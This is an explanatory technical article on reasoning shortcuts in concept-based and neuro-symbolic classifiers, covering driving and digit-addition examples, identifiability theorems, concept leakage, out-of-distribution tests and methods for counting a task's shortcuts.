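# Reasoning shortcuts in concept learning and what out-of-distribution tests reveal about them

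## Concept-based models, reasoning shortcuts and unseen states

A concept-based model is a machine-learning classifier that first predicts a set of named, human-readable properties of its input, called concepts, and then computes a label from them. For example, a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might predict "bone spur present" and "joint space narrow" before it predicts a grade. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the model predicts the wrong concepts but still computes the correct label for every training example. The error can go unnoticed until someone reads the concepts, uses them for another purpose, or gives the model an input with a combination of concepts that was absent from the training data.

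### From image to concepts to label

The design has two parts. A concept extractor, in practice a neural network, turns the input into a score for each concept, usually a probability between 0 and 1. A rule, β, then assigns a label to each concept state, which is one complete setting of all the concepts. Here, g is the input's true concept state and c is the state the model predicts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a medical example in which detectors estimate whether a skin lesion shows features such as streaks, and a front-end model converts those features into a probability of melanoma.

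Kumar and colleagues used this idea for face recognition in 2009, and Lampert and colleagues used it for animal identification the same year, but networks that predict the label directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and called the result a concept bottleneck model (CBM). To build one, a developer takes an ordinary image network, resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty when a unit's output differs from its concept's annotation.

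They tested this on 36,369 knee X-ray examples, with ten clinical concepts and a four-level severity grade, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The models lost little accuracy by using the bottleneck. On the knees, a CBM whose two parts were trained together had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, it misclassified 19.9 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for the standard network.

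In return, the user gets explanations in familiar terms. A radiologist can see that the model predicted severe arthritis because it scored the joint space as narrow, and can check whether the prediction would change without that concept. The radiologist can also correct a concept by hand and have the rule recompute the label, which researchers call an intervention. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But one of their models was trained with so little weight on concept errors that its scores no longer lined up well with the true concepts, and giving it the true values made its grades slightly worse.

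*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests the same point with a control. It raised the scores of the concepts present in an image, then repeated the edits after shuffling which name belonged to which score. The benefit of correction depended on the names matching their scores.

Another attraction is that extractors can be reused. One that recognises pedestrians in one driving task could serve in another, or in formal verification, where software tries to prove statements such as "the vehicle always stops for a pedestrian". In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of work on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out that reuse and readable explanations both depend on the concepts having their intended meaning. The architecture alone does not guarantee this.

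### Learned rules and given rules

A CBM usually learns its rule from data, often as a single linear layer whose weights a user can inspect. Koh and colleagues train their version on images that have both a label and concept annotations. These annotations, called concept supervision, are expensive. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to avoid the expense. Some developers take the annotations from large pre-trained models, which may be unreliable, and others let the network discover concepts without any annotation.

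A neuro-symbolic predictor, by contrast, is given its rule in advance as a logical formula. For a simplified driving task, the formula might be "stop if and only if a pedestrian or a red light is present". Training usually supplies only images and correct actions, so the model has to learn what a pedestrian looks like solely from whether its predicted actions are correct.

In the probabilistic version of such a predictor, the probability of a label y for an image x is

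p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept states c for which β(c) = y.

Suppose the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The vehicle should go only if neither is present, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. Training on an image whose correct action is "stop" raises this probability. But it is the sum of the probabilities of three states (pedestrian only, red light only, both), and it reaches 1 whichever of them has all the probability, so the model can learn to predict "stop" from the wrong concepts, which is a reasoning shortcut.

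The two families overlap. Some neuro-symbolic models learn their rule, and some CBMs train without concept annotations. In those cases, the model can learn wrong concepts and a wrong rule that together still fit the labels. Bortolotti and colleagues call this failure a joint reasoning shortcut.

### The pedestrian and the red light

The driving task is the usual illustration of the problem. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses it to show how a vehicle can obey its rule perfectly with the wrong concepts. The table gives two examples. One extractor labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, and the other labels both as red lights.

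| True state of the street | Correct action | Concepts from the swapping extractor | Concepts from the merging extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Red light only |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only | Red light only |
| Both | Stop | Both | Red light only |

Each of the last two columns is a concept assignment α, which maps the true concept state to the state the model predicts. The intended assignment is the identity, which leaves every state unchanged. Applying the rule to any row of either column gives the correct action. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the assignments, because the table already contains every combination of the two concepts.

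The error does show in the explanation. When a pedestrian is on an otherwise empty road, the model stops but gives a red light as the reason. Someone reading a log of correct stops would have no reason to suspect this, and the names in the formula add to the false confidence. In ordinary logic programming, a symbol called "pedestrian" means what the programmer intends, but here the name only labels a neural network's output, and training on actions does not ensure that the output corresponds to people in the road.

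Marconato and colleagues accept in their 2026 overview that a reasoning shortcut does no harm if the only goal is a correct action that complies with the rule. It does harm when people use the learned concepts to explain the model's decisions or reuse them elsewhere. A verification tool that reused the faulty extractor could certify that the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but this would be little evidence that it stops for actual pedestrians. Further training can also build on the mistake. In a hypothetical example from the overview, if stop signs are added to the task, the model may learn to equate them with its already corrupted concept of a red light.

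### Spurious features and leaking scores

Because of their name, reasoning shortcuts are easily confused with shortcut learning in the broader sense that Geirhos and colleagues discussed in 2020, in which a network relies on an input feature that happens to correlate with the label in training but not elsewhere. A bird classifier, for example, may rely on the background instead of the bird. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues give the example of patients with poor mobility, who are more likely to be X-rayed on a mobile scanner. A model can then grade arthritis partly from traces of the scanner, and it fails when another hospital uses different equipment.

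The driving confusion doesn't depend on such a coincidence in the data. Pedestrians and red lights are real reasons to stop, and the two errors in the table remain even if every combination appears equally often. The ambiguity arises because the rule gives the same action for different concept states and the extractor is flexible enough to exploit this.

Wang and colleagues use concepts to protect against spurious features. Changing the scanner does not change whether a bone spur is present, so a model that predicts only from bone spurs and similar findings should not depend on the scanner. This argument assumes that the concepts already have the right meanings, so it offers no protection when a model has learned them from labels alone and may have learned the wrong meanings.

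Concept leakage is a different fault again. It occurs when a concept's score carries information that the concept itself does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the definition in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Leakage from the label means

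I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept Cⱼ in place of Y. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns both comparisons into scores that measure the excess information.

Leakage is possible because a score such as 0.73 can carry more information than a yes or a no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that fractional scores encode much more than the concepts they stand for, even when those concepts are unrelated to the task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this with datasets whose concepts, by design, gave no information about the label. A model that passed on fractional scores still classified with high accuracy, but rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced its accuracy to about 0.5, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

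*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that a model can predict concepts accurately and still have leakage. The paper tests for this by training two simple classifiers on the concepts least correlated with the label, one using their true values and the other using the model's scores. If the classifier using the scores predicts the label better, the scores contain information about the label that the true values don't.

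In the driving example of a reasoning shortcut, by contrast, rounding would change nothing because every entry in the table is already yes or no. The merging extractor even provides less information than the true concepts, because it does not distinguish a pedestrian from a red light.

A reasoning shortcut can occur even when no concept is missing from the list. In the driving task, the two concepts fully determine the action, but the model can still get them wrong. By contrast, Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage as benign specifically when a concept is missing. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" may need the extra information to be accurate.

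The term "reasoning shortcut" is also used separately in research on language models. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal used it to describe question-answering systems that match keywords instead of combining the facts a question requires.

### Unseen states and other kinds of novelty

The training support is the set of concept states that occur in the training data, and any state outside it is unseen. Whether a shortcut causes visible errors on unseen states depends on the task. A toy example from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues shows how such errors can arise. A model learns to add two handwritten digits from only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The rule of addition is fixed, and the extractor reads each digit separately.

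A model can fit the training data while reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The training sums still come out right, because 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both equal 9, and 3 + 2 and 1 + 4 both equal 5. Given 4 and 2, however, the model reads them as 3 and 4 and answers 7 instead of 6. The training data included both digits but not this pair. Ten digits make 100 ordered pairs, and 98 of them are unseen states here. The driving confusion, by contrast, gives the correct action in all four states of the street, so no new combination can expose it while the rule stays the same.

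So it matters how the test data differ from the training data. Researchers call any data unlike the training data "out of distribution" (OOD), a term that covers at least three kinds of change.

Images that look new may show familiar concept states. Koh and colleagues tested this case by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto other scenes. Each species had its own type of background in training, and the pairings were shuffled at test time. The concept states did not change, because the annotations give all birds of a species the same attributes. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images, and the CBMs misclassified between 48 and 50 per cent. Koh and colleagues warned that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily bring this advantage. The experiment tests whether a model relies on spurious features, in this case the background. A model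 that consistently swapped two concepts could still pass if it recognised the birds.

Familiar concepts may also occur in new combinations, which are unseen states in the strict sense. Bortolotti and colleagues use a task in which the model must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. Even–odd pairs appear only in the test, although every digit appears in training.

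The third possibility is that the rule changes while the concepts stay the same, as when the extractor is moved from an ordinary car to an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. The images and their concept states can be familiar, but the labels for those states change. A confusion between concepts that was harmless under the old rule may then produce a wrong action under the new one.

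An OOD label test runs the model on data that are new in one of these ways and checks its labels. It needs correct labels for the new data but no concept annotations, so it takes less annotation work than concept supervision. OOD detection is a different task. It flags inputs that are unlike the training data, whatever label the model gives them, so its results can differ from those of a label test. A detector that looks for unusual images might not flag an unseen combination of ordinary digits that the model mislabels, but might flag a woodland bird in a coffee shop that the model labels correctly.

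## Why correct labels do not guarantee correct concepts

Training on labels checks a model's predicted labels but not its predicted concepts. Correct labels guarantee correct concepts only if every wrong assignment of concepts would produce a wrong label somewhere in the training data, and many rules do not meet this condition. Several groups have proved when the condition holds and when it fails, and their theorems differ mainly in their assumptions about the extractor and the training data.

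### The formal model

Write f for the extractor, which gives each input x a probability distribution over concept states, and β for the rule, as before. To compare predictions with the true state g, Marconato and colleagues average the extractor's output over all inputs that share that state:

α(g) = E[ f(x) | the true state of x is g ].

This α is the concept assignment. If the extractor always predicts the same state for a given g, the assignment is deterministic, as with the swapping and merging extractors in the driving table. Otherwise α(g) is a mixture, for instance 70 per cent "pedestrian only" and 30 per cent "red light only". Because α is an average, it doesn't distinguish a model that is undecided about every pedestrian from one that confidently calls half of all pedestrians red lights.

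A deterministic assignment is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training support.

A mixture is a shortcut if it meets the same condition, with β applied to the whole distribution. The deterministic condition involves only states and labels, so anyone with the rule and a list of the training states can check it without images or a network.

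It also applies to several kinds of neuro-symbolic predictor. DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, uses the sum of state probabilities from the previous section. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Abductive learning takes the concept states that would give the correct label, picks the one closest to the model's prediction, and trains the extractor on it. But once an extractor is certain of a single state, the rule gives the same label in all of these systems, so they have the same deterministic shortcuts. Mixtures can differ, because the systems combine probabilities in different ways.

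### Where the assumptions fail

The analysis assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the input. This assumption fails when a van hides a pedestrian from the camera, or when a scrawled digit could be a 4 or a 9. A good extractor should then output a probability, so its assignment will not be exactly the identity even though it has made no avoidable mistake.

Another assumption is that each concept state has exactly one label. Suppose the rule permits both "straight on" and "turn" at a clear junction, and drivers in the training data go straight on 70 per cent of the time. A predictor that divides its probability evenly between the permitted actions gives "straight on" only 0.5 when it correctly identifies the junction as clear. It fits the data better than this if it wrongly assigns a probability of 0.4 to the side road being closed. Only "straight on" is permitted when the side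 road is closed, so the probability of "straight on" rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which matches the data. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that when states can have several labels, the only best-fitting predictors may be mixtures that cannot be built from deterministic ones.

The label must also depend on the input only through the listed concepts. If the drivers also stop for stop signs, and the list has no concept for stop signs, a model that predicts every listed concept correctly will still get some labels wrong.

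Clean benchmark tasks often satisfy all these assumptions. In digit addition, each image shows a recognisable digit and each pair of digits has one sum. So the failures described below do not come from noisy images, wrong labels or an incomplete rule.

### Two states with the same label

Suppose two different states, g₁ and g₂, have the same label, and let f* be an extractor that always predicts the true state. We can easily construct a wrong extractor that fits the labels as well as f* does.

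1. Let α swap g₁ and g₂ and leave every other state unchanged.
2. Let f run f* and then apply α to the result. A sufficiently flexible network can represent f.
3. On an input whose true state is g₁, f predicts g₂. The rule then gives β(g₂), which equals β(g₁), the correct label. The same holds with g₁ and g₂ exchanged, and on all other inputs f and f* agree.
4. Both extractors therefore give every correct label a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and no log-likelihood can be higher, so both reach the maximum on any dataset.

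More data cannot separate the two extractors, because each new example adds 0 to both log-likelihoods. Marconato and colleagues state that, with infinite data, a predictor maximizes the likelihood if and only if its label distribution matches the true one on almost every input. In such cases, statisticians say that the data do not identify the extractor.

If each label in training came from only one concept state, the construction would be impossible, and correct labels would guarantee correct concepts. But when a task has more concept states than labels, at least two states must share a label. The driving task has four states and two actions, and digit addition has 100 digit pairs and 19 sums.

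The error can affect only some images of a state. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, consider two extractors that agree on every input except one, for which they predict different states with the same label. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore recognise every pedestrian but one without increasing its training loss. He and Li argue that a useful guarantee requires restricting the extractor, for example by making it treat all images of the same concept alike.

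The proof shows that a wrong extractor can fit as well as the right one, but not that gradient descent will find the wrong one.

### States that never occur in training

Shortcuts can arise even when no two states share a label, because the condition β(α(g)) = β(g) covers only the training support. The loss contains no term for states outside that support, so it doesn't constrain α on them.

Suppose the driving data never show a pedestrian and a red light together, and the extractor is correct on the three states that do occur. When both first appear together, it may still predict any of the four states, because all four possibilities have the same training loss. Predicting "both" would be correct. Predicting "pedestrian only" or "red light only" would be wrong, but the vehicle would still stop. If the extractor predicted "neither", the vehicle would drive through.

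The last three are reasoning shortcuts by the formal definition, even though the extractor is correct on every training image. Marconato and colleagues separate this case from the one in which the extractor is already wrong during training, and the two cases need different remedies. Adding examples with both a pedestrian and a red light would penalise the output "neither", because it gives the wrong action. It would not penalise confusing pedestrians with red lights, which persists even when the data are complete, as the driving table showed.

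When the training distribution includes every concept state, the only remaining problem is ambiguity among the seen states. If some states are missing, the same model can have both this ambiguity and the problem caused by unseen states.

### Sixty ways to read four digits

The two training sums from the previous section, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, are small enough that we can count every possible assignment. A single extractor reads each digit separately, so an assignment specifies a reading for each of 4, 5, 3 and 2.

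The readings of 4 and 5 must add up to 9. Ten ordered pairs of digits do this, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The readings of 3 and 2 must add up to 5, and six ordered pairs do this, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. Any pair from the first group can go with any pair from the second, which gives 10 × 6 = 60 assignments, only one of which is correct. These counts are calculated from the toy example and are not published figures.

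| Assignment | 4 read as | 5 read as | 3 read as | 2 read as | Training sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9 and 5 |
| Swapped within each sum | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 and 5 |
| The earlier example | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 and 5 |
| Two digits merged | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9 and 5 |

The third assignment gives 7 for the unseen pair (2, 4). The last one maps both 5 and 3 to 5, an example of concept collapse. Of the 60 assignments, 24 merge digits in this way and 36 keep the four digits distinct.

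The 60 assignments cover only the digits that occur in training. The extractor can read each of the other six (0, 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9) as any of ten values, which multiplies the total by a million, to 60 million. More images of the same two pairs, in different handwriting, would not reduce either count.

Reading the digits separately does have an advantage. If the extractor happens to read 2, 3, 4 and 5 correctly, it also gets all 16 pairs made from them right, including the 14 unseen ones. An extractor that processes both digits together also has 60 ways to fit the two training states, but even if it reads both states correctly, it can still misread an unseen pair such as (2, 4).

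An extractor that processes both digits together can learn the wrong concepts even when the training set contains all 100 pairs. It can report the digits in reverse order, reading (4, 5) as (5, 4), and still get every sum right. A single extractor that reads each digit separately cannot do this. With all 100 pairs, it must read every digit correctly to get every sum right. For example, the pair (4, 4) has to give 8, so twice its reading of 4 is 8, and the same argument works for every other digit.

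### Extremality and mixtures

An extractor can also divide its probability among several concept states, so ruling out deterministic shortcuts may not be enough. Bortolotti and colleagues show that ruling them out is enough if the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

A mixture of two concept states c and c′ with different labels gives c probability λ and c′ probability 1 − λ, where 0 < λ < 1. Extremality requires the most probable label under this mixture to have a lower probability than the larger of the top-label probabilities under c and c′ alone. In digit addition, the states (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the sums 1 and 2 with certainty. An even mixture of them gives each sum probability 0.5, so the model is less confident in its answer than it would be with either state alone.

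If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, a probabilistic predictor with a fixed rule cannot have shortcuts made of mixtures either. Suppose its extractor uses mixtures and still gives every training label a probability of 1. The probability of the correct label is the total probability of all states that have this label, so every state in the mixture must have the correct label. Choosing one state from the mixture for each g therefore gives a deterministic assignment that also fits every label. If the mixture gives any probability to a wrong state, choosing that state gives a deterministic shortcut. As Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem, any predictor that reaches maximum likelihood on a task without deterministic shortcuts has recovered the true extractor on the training inputs.

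Extremality does not hold for every system. It fails, for example, when a layer picks the most probable concept state and applies the rule to that state alone. An extractor could give the true state a probability of 0.6 and a state with a different label 0.4, and the layer would still output the correct label with certainty, so nothing would push the 0.6 towards 1. Marconato and colleagues report that extremality holds for probabilistic logic systems such as DeepProbLog, and for Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators.

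Extremality does not remove the deterministic shortcuts themselves. If a probabilistic predictor has two deterministic solutions, infinitely many mixtures of them fit equally well, although a particular network may be unable to represent them all. For example, DeepProbLog treats concepts as independent, so if it gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25. It therefore cannot express an even choice between "pedestrian only" and "red light only".

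### Knowledge complexity and unbounded concept error

Statistical learning theory asks a related question: if a model's label error is low, how high can its concept error be? Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, answer it using a quantity called knowledge complexity. For a given label y, count the concept states that do not give y under the rule. The knowledge complexity is the average of this count over the labels in the data:

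KC = E[ number of states c with β(c) ≠ y ].

A high value means that each label rules out many states. If the task has N concept states, the maximum is N − 1, which requires that each observed label be compatible with only one state.

In the driving task, "go" rules out three of the four states and "stop" rules out one. If the two actions are equally common, the complexity is 2 out of a maximum of 3. In the two-sum training set, a sum of 9 rules out 90 of the 100 pairs and a sum of 5 rules out 94. With equal numbers of each, the complexity is 92 out of a maximum of 99, a larger share of the maximum than in the driving task.

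Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the complexity is below the maximum and the extractor is unrestricted, an extractor can have zero label risk and arbitrarily large concept risk. Label risk is the average of −log p(correct label), and concept risk is the average of −log p(true state). For example, if an extractor assigns a probability of 0.01 to the true state for an image of a pedestrian, and the rest to "red light only", the label risk is 0 because both states mean "stop", but the concept risk on that image is 4.6. At a probability of one in a million, the concept risk is 13.8, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

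An unbounded concept risk may be less serious in practice than it sounds. The logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes, so even a model that is wrong about only one rare state can have an enormous concept risk. We can't tell from the theorem what share of concepts is wrong.

Knowledge complexity alone also doesn't show whether a task is safe for a more restricted extractor. Digit addition with all 100 pairs equally common has a complexity of 93.3, barely above the 92 of the two-sum training set. Yet a single extractor that reads each digit separately has only one solution with the complete data, but 60 ways to read just four digits with the two sums. The measure does have some experimental support as a rough guide, since shortcut risk fell as knowledge complexity rose in tests by Yang and colleagues. For abductive learning, results also depended strongly on how the system measured the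 distance between a predicted state and the possible corrections.

### One classifier for every object

Label error can limit concept error if the extractor is more restricted. In *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) study factorised extractors that apply the same classifier to each of k objects, and assume that the objects are drawn independently from the same distribution.

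The k-unambiguity condition comes from a worst case in which every object in the data is the same image of a digit. Suppose the digit is a 3 and the classifier reads it as a 5. With two objects per example, the error shows only if the rule gives (3, 3) and (5, 5) different labels. A rule is k-unambiguous if, for any two different values v and w, it gives k objects that all have value v a different label from k objects that all have value w.

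Addition and multiplication both pass. For example, 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 give different results. Exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. With XOR, a classifier that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right, even though it gets every concept wrong.

When the rule is k-unambiguous, Wang and colleagues show that, as the label risk approaches zero,

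concept risk ≤ O( label risk^(1/k) ).

Each risk here is the share of predictions that are wrong. To see where the power comes from, suppose a fraction p of all objects are 3s that the classifier misreads as 5s. If the objects are independent, the chance that all k of them are misread this way is p^k, and the label must then be wrong. The label error is therefore at least p^k, so p is at most the kth root of the label error.

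The guarantee can be weak. With two objects and ten possible values, there are 90 possible confusions, and adding up their contributions gives a concept error of at most √(90 × label error). If the label error is 1 in 10,000, the classifier misreads at most about 9.5 per cent of digits, but if it is 1 in 100, the limit rises to 95 per cent.

Addition has a much tighter bound than this general one because misreading one digit changes the sum whatever the other digit is. Wang and colleagues prove that for rules with this extra property, the concept risk is at most proportional to the label risk. For two-digit addition with a label error of 1 per cent, a similar calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.5 per cent on misread digits. Multiplication lacks the property because when the first digit is 0, misreading the second doesn't change the product (0 × 1 = 0 × 2).

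These are worst-case results, and training can go much better. The number of examples their general theorem requires grows very quickly with k, but Wang and colleagues report more than 98 per cent accuracy for classifiers trained on known weighted sums of up to ten digits.

The argument requires the digits in a pair to be drawn independently. The rule in the two-sum example is k-unambiguous, but 59 of the 60 readings are wrong. The theorem doesn't apply because 4 always comes with 5, so (4, 4) never occurs. If each digit were drawn independently from the four, all 16 pairs would eventually appear, and the pairs of equal digits would determine the reading of each digit.

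Using a separate classifier for each position weakens the guarantee too. If the left digit is always 1 and the right digit is always 7, the left classifier can output 7 and the right classifier 1, and the sum will still be 8. To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues have to assume that no classifier is almost always wrong. A few concept annotations could establish this.

### Learning as a constraint problem

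He and Li reduce the question to what they call the derived constraint satisfaction problem. They assume that the extractor has already sorted the images into groups, one for each true concept value, and only has to assign a name to each group. Each group is a variable, each concept value is a possible name, and each training example is a constraint that the names must satisfy. A standard solver can list the solutions.

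They prove that a task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. "Learnable" here means that fitting the labels of enough examples makes the concept error arbitrarily small. If there are two solutions, both fit every label but at least one is wrong, so more data cannot help.

Addition and multiplication each have one solution, but addition modulo 9, which keeps only the remainder after division by 9, has more than one, because 0 and 9 leave the same remainder and can swap names. He and Li use d for the number of groups whose names differ between solutions. Here d is 2 out of L = 10 groups, and they give d/L, or 20 per cent, as an upper limit on the average concept error with unlimited data. To get this limit, they treat all groups as equally common. If half of the images showed a 0 or a 9, swapping the two names would produce a concept error of 50 per cent.

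Two tasks that each have several solutions can become learnable when combined, because the concepts the extractor assigns must satisfy the constraints of both. Addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4 each leave all ten digits uncertain, but He and Li found that the two together have a single solution. Combining modulo 2 with modulo 3 only reduces the number of uncertain digits from ten to eight.

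That 8 assumes that the extractor never gives two groups the same name. A collapsing extractor, which does, can read the digits 0 to 9 as 3, 4, 5, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, getting all ten digits wrong but every remainder right. He and Li pre-trained their networks to encourage well-separated groups, but a network trained from scratch may not have them.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. Marconato and colleagues summarise its main condition as the requirement that swapping two concept values never turns one valid assignment into another. This condition is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. In addition modulo 10, reading any two digits as each other makes some sums wrong, so the condition holds. But shifting every digit by five places (reading 0 as 5, 1 as 6, and 5 as 0) changes each sum by a multiple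 of 10, which leaves every remainder the same.

### Guarantees and the training support

Most of these guarantees do not cover unseen states. The identifiability theorem shows that the learned extractor equals the true one on almost every input from the training distribution. Concept risk is also an average over that distribution. A digit that never occurs in training contributes nothing to it, and a digit that makes up 1 per cent of the images contributes at most 1 per cent, even if the model misreads it every time. The extractor's error could be far higher on data where that digit is common.

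He and Li's guarantee assumes that every possible combination of concepts occurs with at least some minimum probability. The number of examples it requires is essentially the number needed to see every combination at least once. For addition with 100 equally likely pairs, the chance of missing at least one pair falls below 1 per cent after about 920 examples. If the training process excludes a pair, no number of examples is enough. Marconato and colleagues likewise conclude that a low concept risk rules out all reasoning shortcuts only when the training support contains every concept state.

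Any guarantee about an unseen state therefore has to come from a restriction on the extractor. A classifier that processes digits one at a time classifies an image of a 4 the same way whichever pair it appears in, so if it is correct in a familiar pair, it is also correct in a new one. A network that processes a whole street scene at once lacks this restriction, so it can recognise pedestrians and red lights perfectly when they appear separately but miss both when they appear together.

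## How many shortcuts a task admits

The condition for a reasoning shortcut involves only states and labels, so we can count a task's shortcuts before training a model. The count depends on the rule, the states in the training data and the assignments that the extractor can represent. Changing the extractor alone can reduce the count from hundreds of thousands to zero.

### The counting theorem

Marconato and colleagues proved the general result in 2023. It applies when the input determines the concept state and the concept state determines the label. The number of deterministic assignments that fit the training labels is then

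Σ 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training support }, summed over all α in A.

Here A is the set of assignments that the extractor can represent, and 1{ } equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the assignments that give the correct label for every training state. The identity is always one of them, so the number of shortcuts is the sum minus one.

Checking every assignment soon becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. With k binary concepts there are 2^k states, and an unrestricted extractor can map each of them to any state, which gives (2^k)^(2^k) assignments. That is 256 for two concepts and about 16.8 million for three. For BDD-OIA, a driving dataset with 21 binary concepts, the number of assignments has more than 13 million digits.

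For an unrestricted extractor, however, there is a closed form, because the choice for one state doesn't limit the choice for another. A seen state g can go to any state with the same label. Call the number of such states n(g), including g itself. An unseen state can go to any of the N states in the concept space. With u unseen states, the number of fitting assignments is

∏ n(g) × N^u, with the product taken over all seen states g.

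In the driving task, one state means "go" and three mean "stop", so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments fit the training labels when all four states appear in training. One of these is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the swapping and merging extractors. If the training data include no example with both a pedestrian and a red light, the last factor rises from 3 to 4 and the total rises to 36.

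Two-bit XOR is more evenly balanced. The states 00 and 11 have label 0, and 01 and 10 have label 1, so a model can map each seen state to either of two states and still predict the correct label.

| Extractor | States in training | Fitting assignments | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | All four | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 15 |
| Unrestricted | Any three | 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 | 31 |
| Factorised | All four, or any three | 2 | 1 |

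A factorised extractor can read a bit in only four ways: correctly, reversed, always as 0 or always as 1. A constant reading misses changes that should alter the label, and reversing just one bit makes every label wrong, so the extractor must either read both bits correctly or reverse both. Removing a state doubles the count for an unrestricted extractor but leaves the factorised count at two, because the other three states still rule out every other pair of readings.

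When training covers every state, we can group the factors by label, and a label with n states contributes n^n. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derived this version in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* and applied it to three-bit parity, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Each label has four of the eight states, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 assignments fit the labels.

They also counted the assignments that remain if the model must be able to reconstruct its input from the predicted concepts. Each state must then get a different prediction, so an assignment can only permute the four states of each parity among themselves. That leaves 4! × 4! = 576 assignments, of which 575 are shortcuts.

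A second rule over the same concepts can also reduce the count, as in He and Li's combined tasks. In the two-sum example, the digit reader had 60 ways to fit 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose it must also get the products right, 20 and 6. Only 4 and 5 have the sum 9 and the product 20, and only 2 and 3 have the sum 5 and the product 6. Each pair can be in either order, so 4 of the 60 assignments remain.

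### Counting with a logic solver

The closed form fails for factorised extractors. If a digit reader takes a 3 for a 5 in one pair, it does so in every pair, so the choices for different states are linked and we can't just multiply the number of choices for each state. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents countrss, a tool for this case, as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts.

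The tool turns the question into one about a logical formula:

1. It creates a true/false variable for each combination of a true concept value and a predicted value. The variable is true if the extractor reads the first as the second.
2. It requires every true value to have exactly one reading. Several true values may share a reading, so the count includes concept collapse.
3. For each training state, it derives the predicted state from these variables and requires the rule to give the correct label.
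4. It passes the formula to a model counter, a program that counts the ways to make a formula true. Logicians call each of these ways a model.

For the two-sum example, this formula would have 40 variables, ten possible readings for each of four digits, and the counter would return 60.

countrss assumes that each predicted concept depends on one true concept. Without this restriction, it would count all the assignments that an unrestricted extractor allows, for which the closed form already suffices. (The version of that formula in the appendix of the rsbench paper has an extra exponent and would give 256 for two-bit XOR instead of 16.) The tool does allow an extractor to attach a concept to the wrong object, for example by reporting the second bit in first place. This is useful for scenes whose objects have no natural order.

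Bortolotti and colleagues ran countrss on three-bit AND, whose label is 1 only if all three bits are 1, and on three-bit parity. With all eight states in training, it found 6 assignments for AND and 24 for parity. They call all of these shortcuts, but each total includes the intended assignment, so AND has 5 shortcuts and parity has 23.

We can reproduce both totals by hand. Three bits can appear in six orders. AND allows no flipped bits, so only those six mappings fit. Parity also stays the same when the extractor flips two of the bits, and there are three ways to choose which two. Including the case with no flips, each order has four options, which gives 24 mappings.

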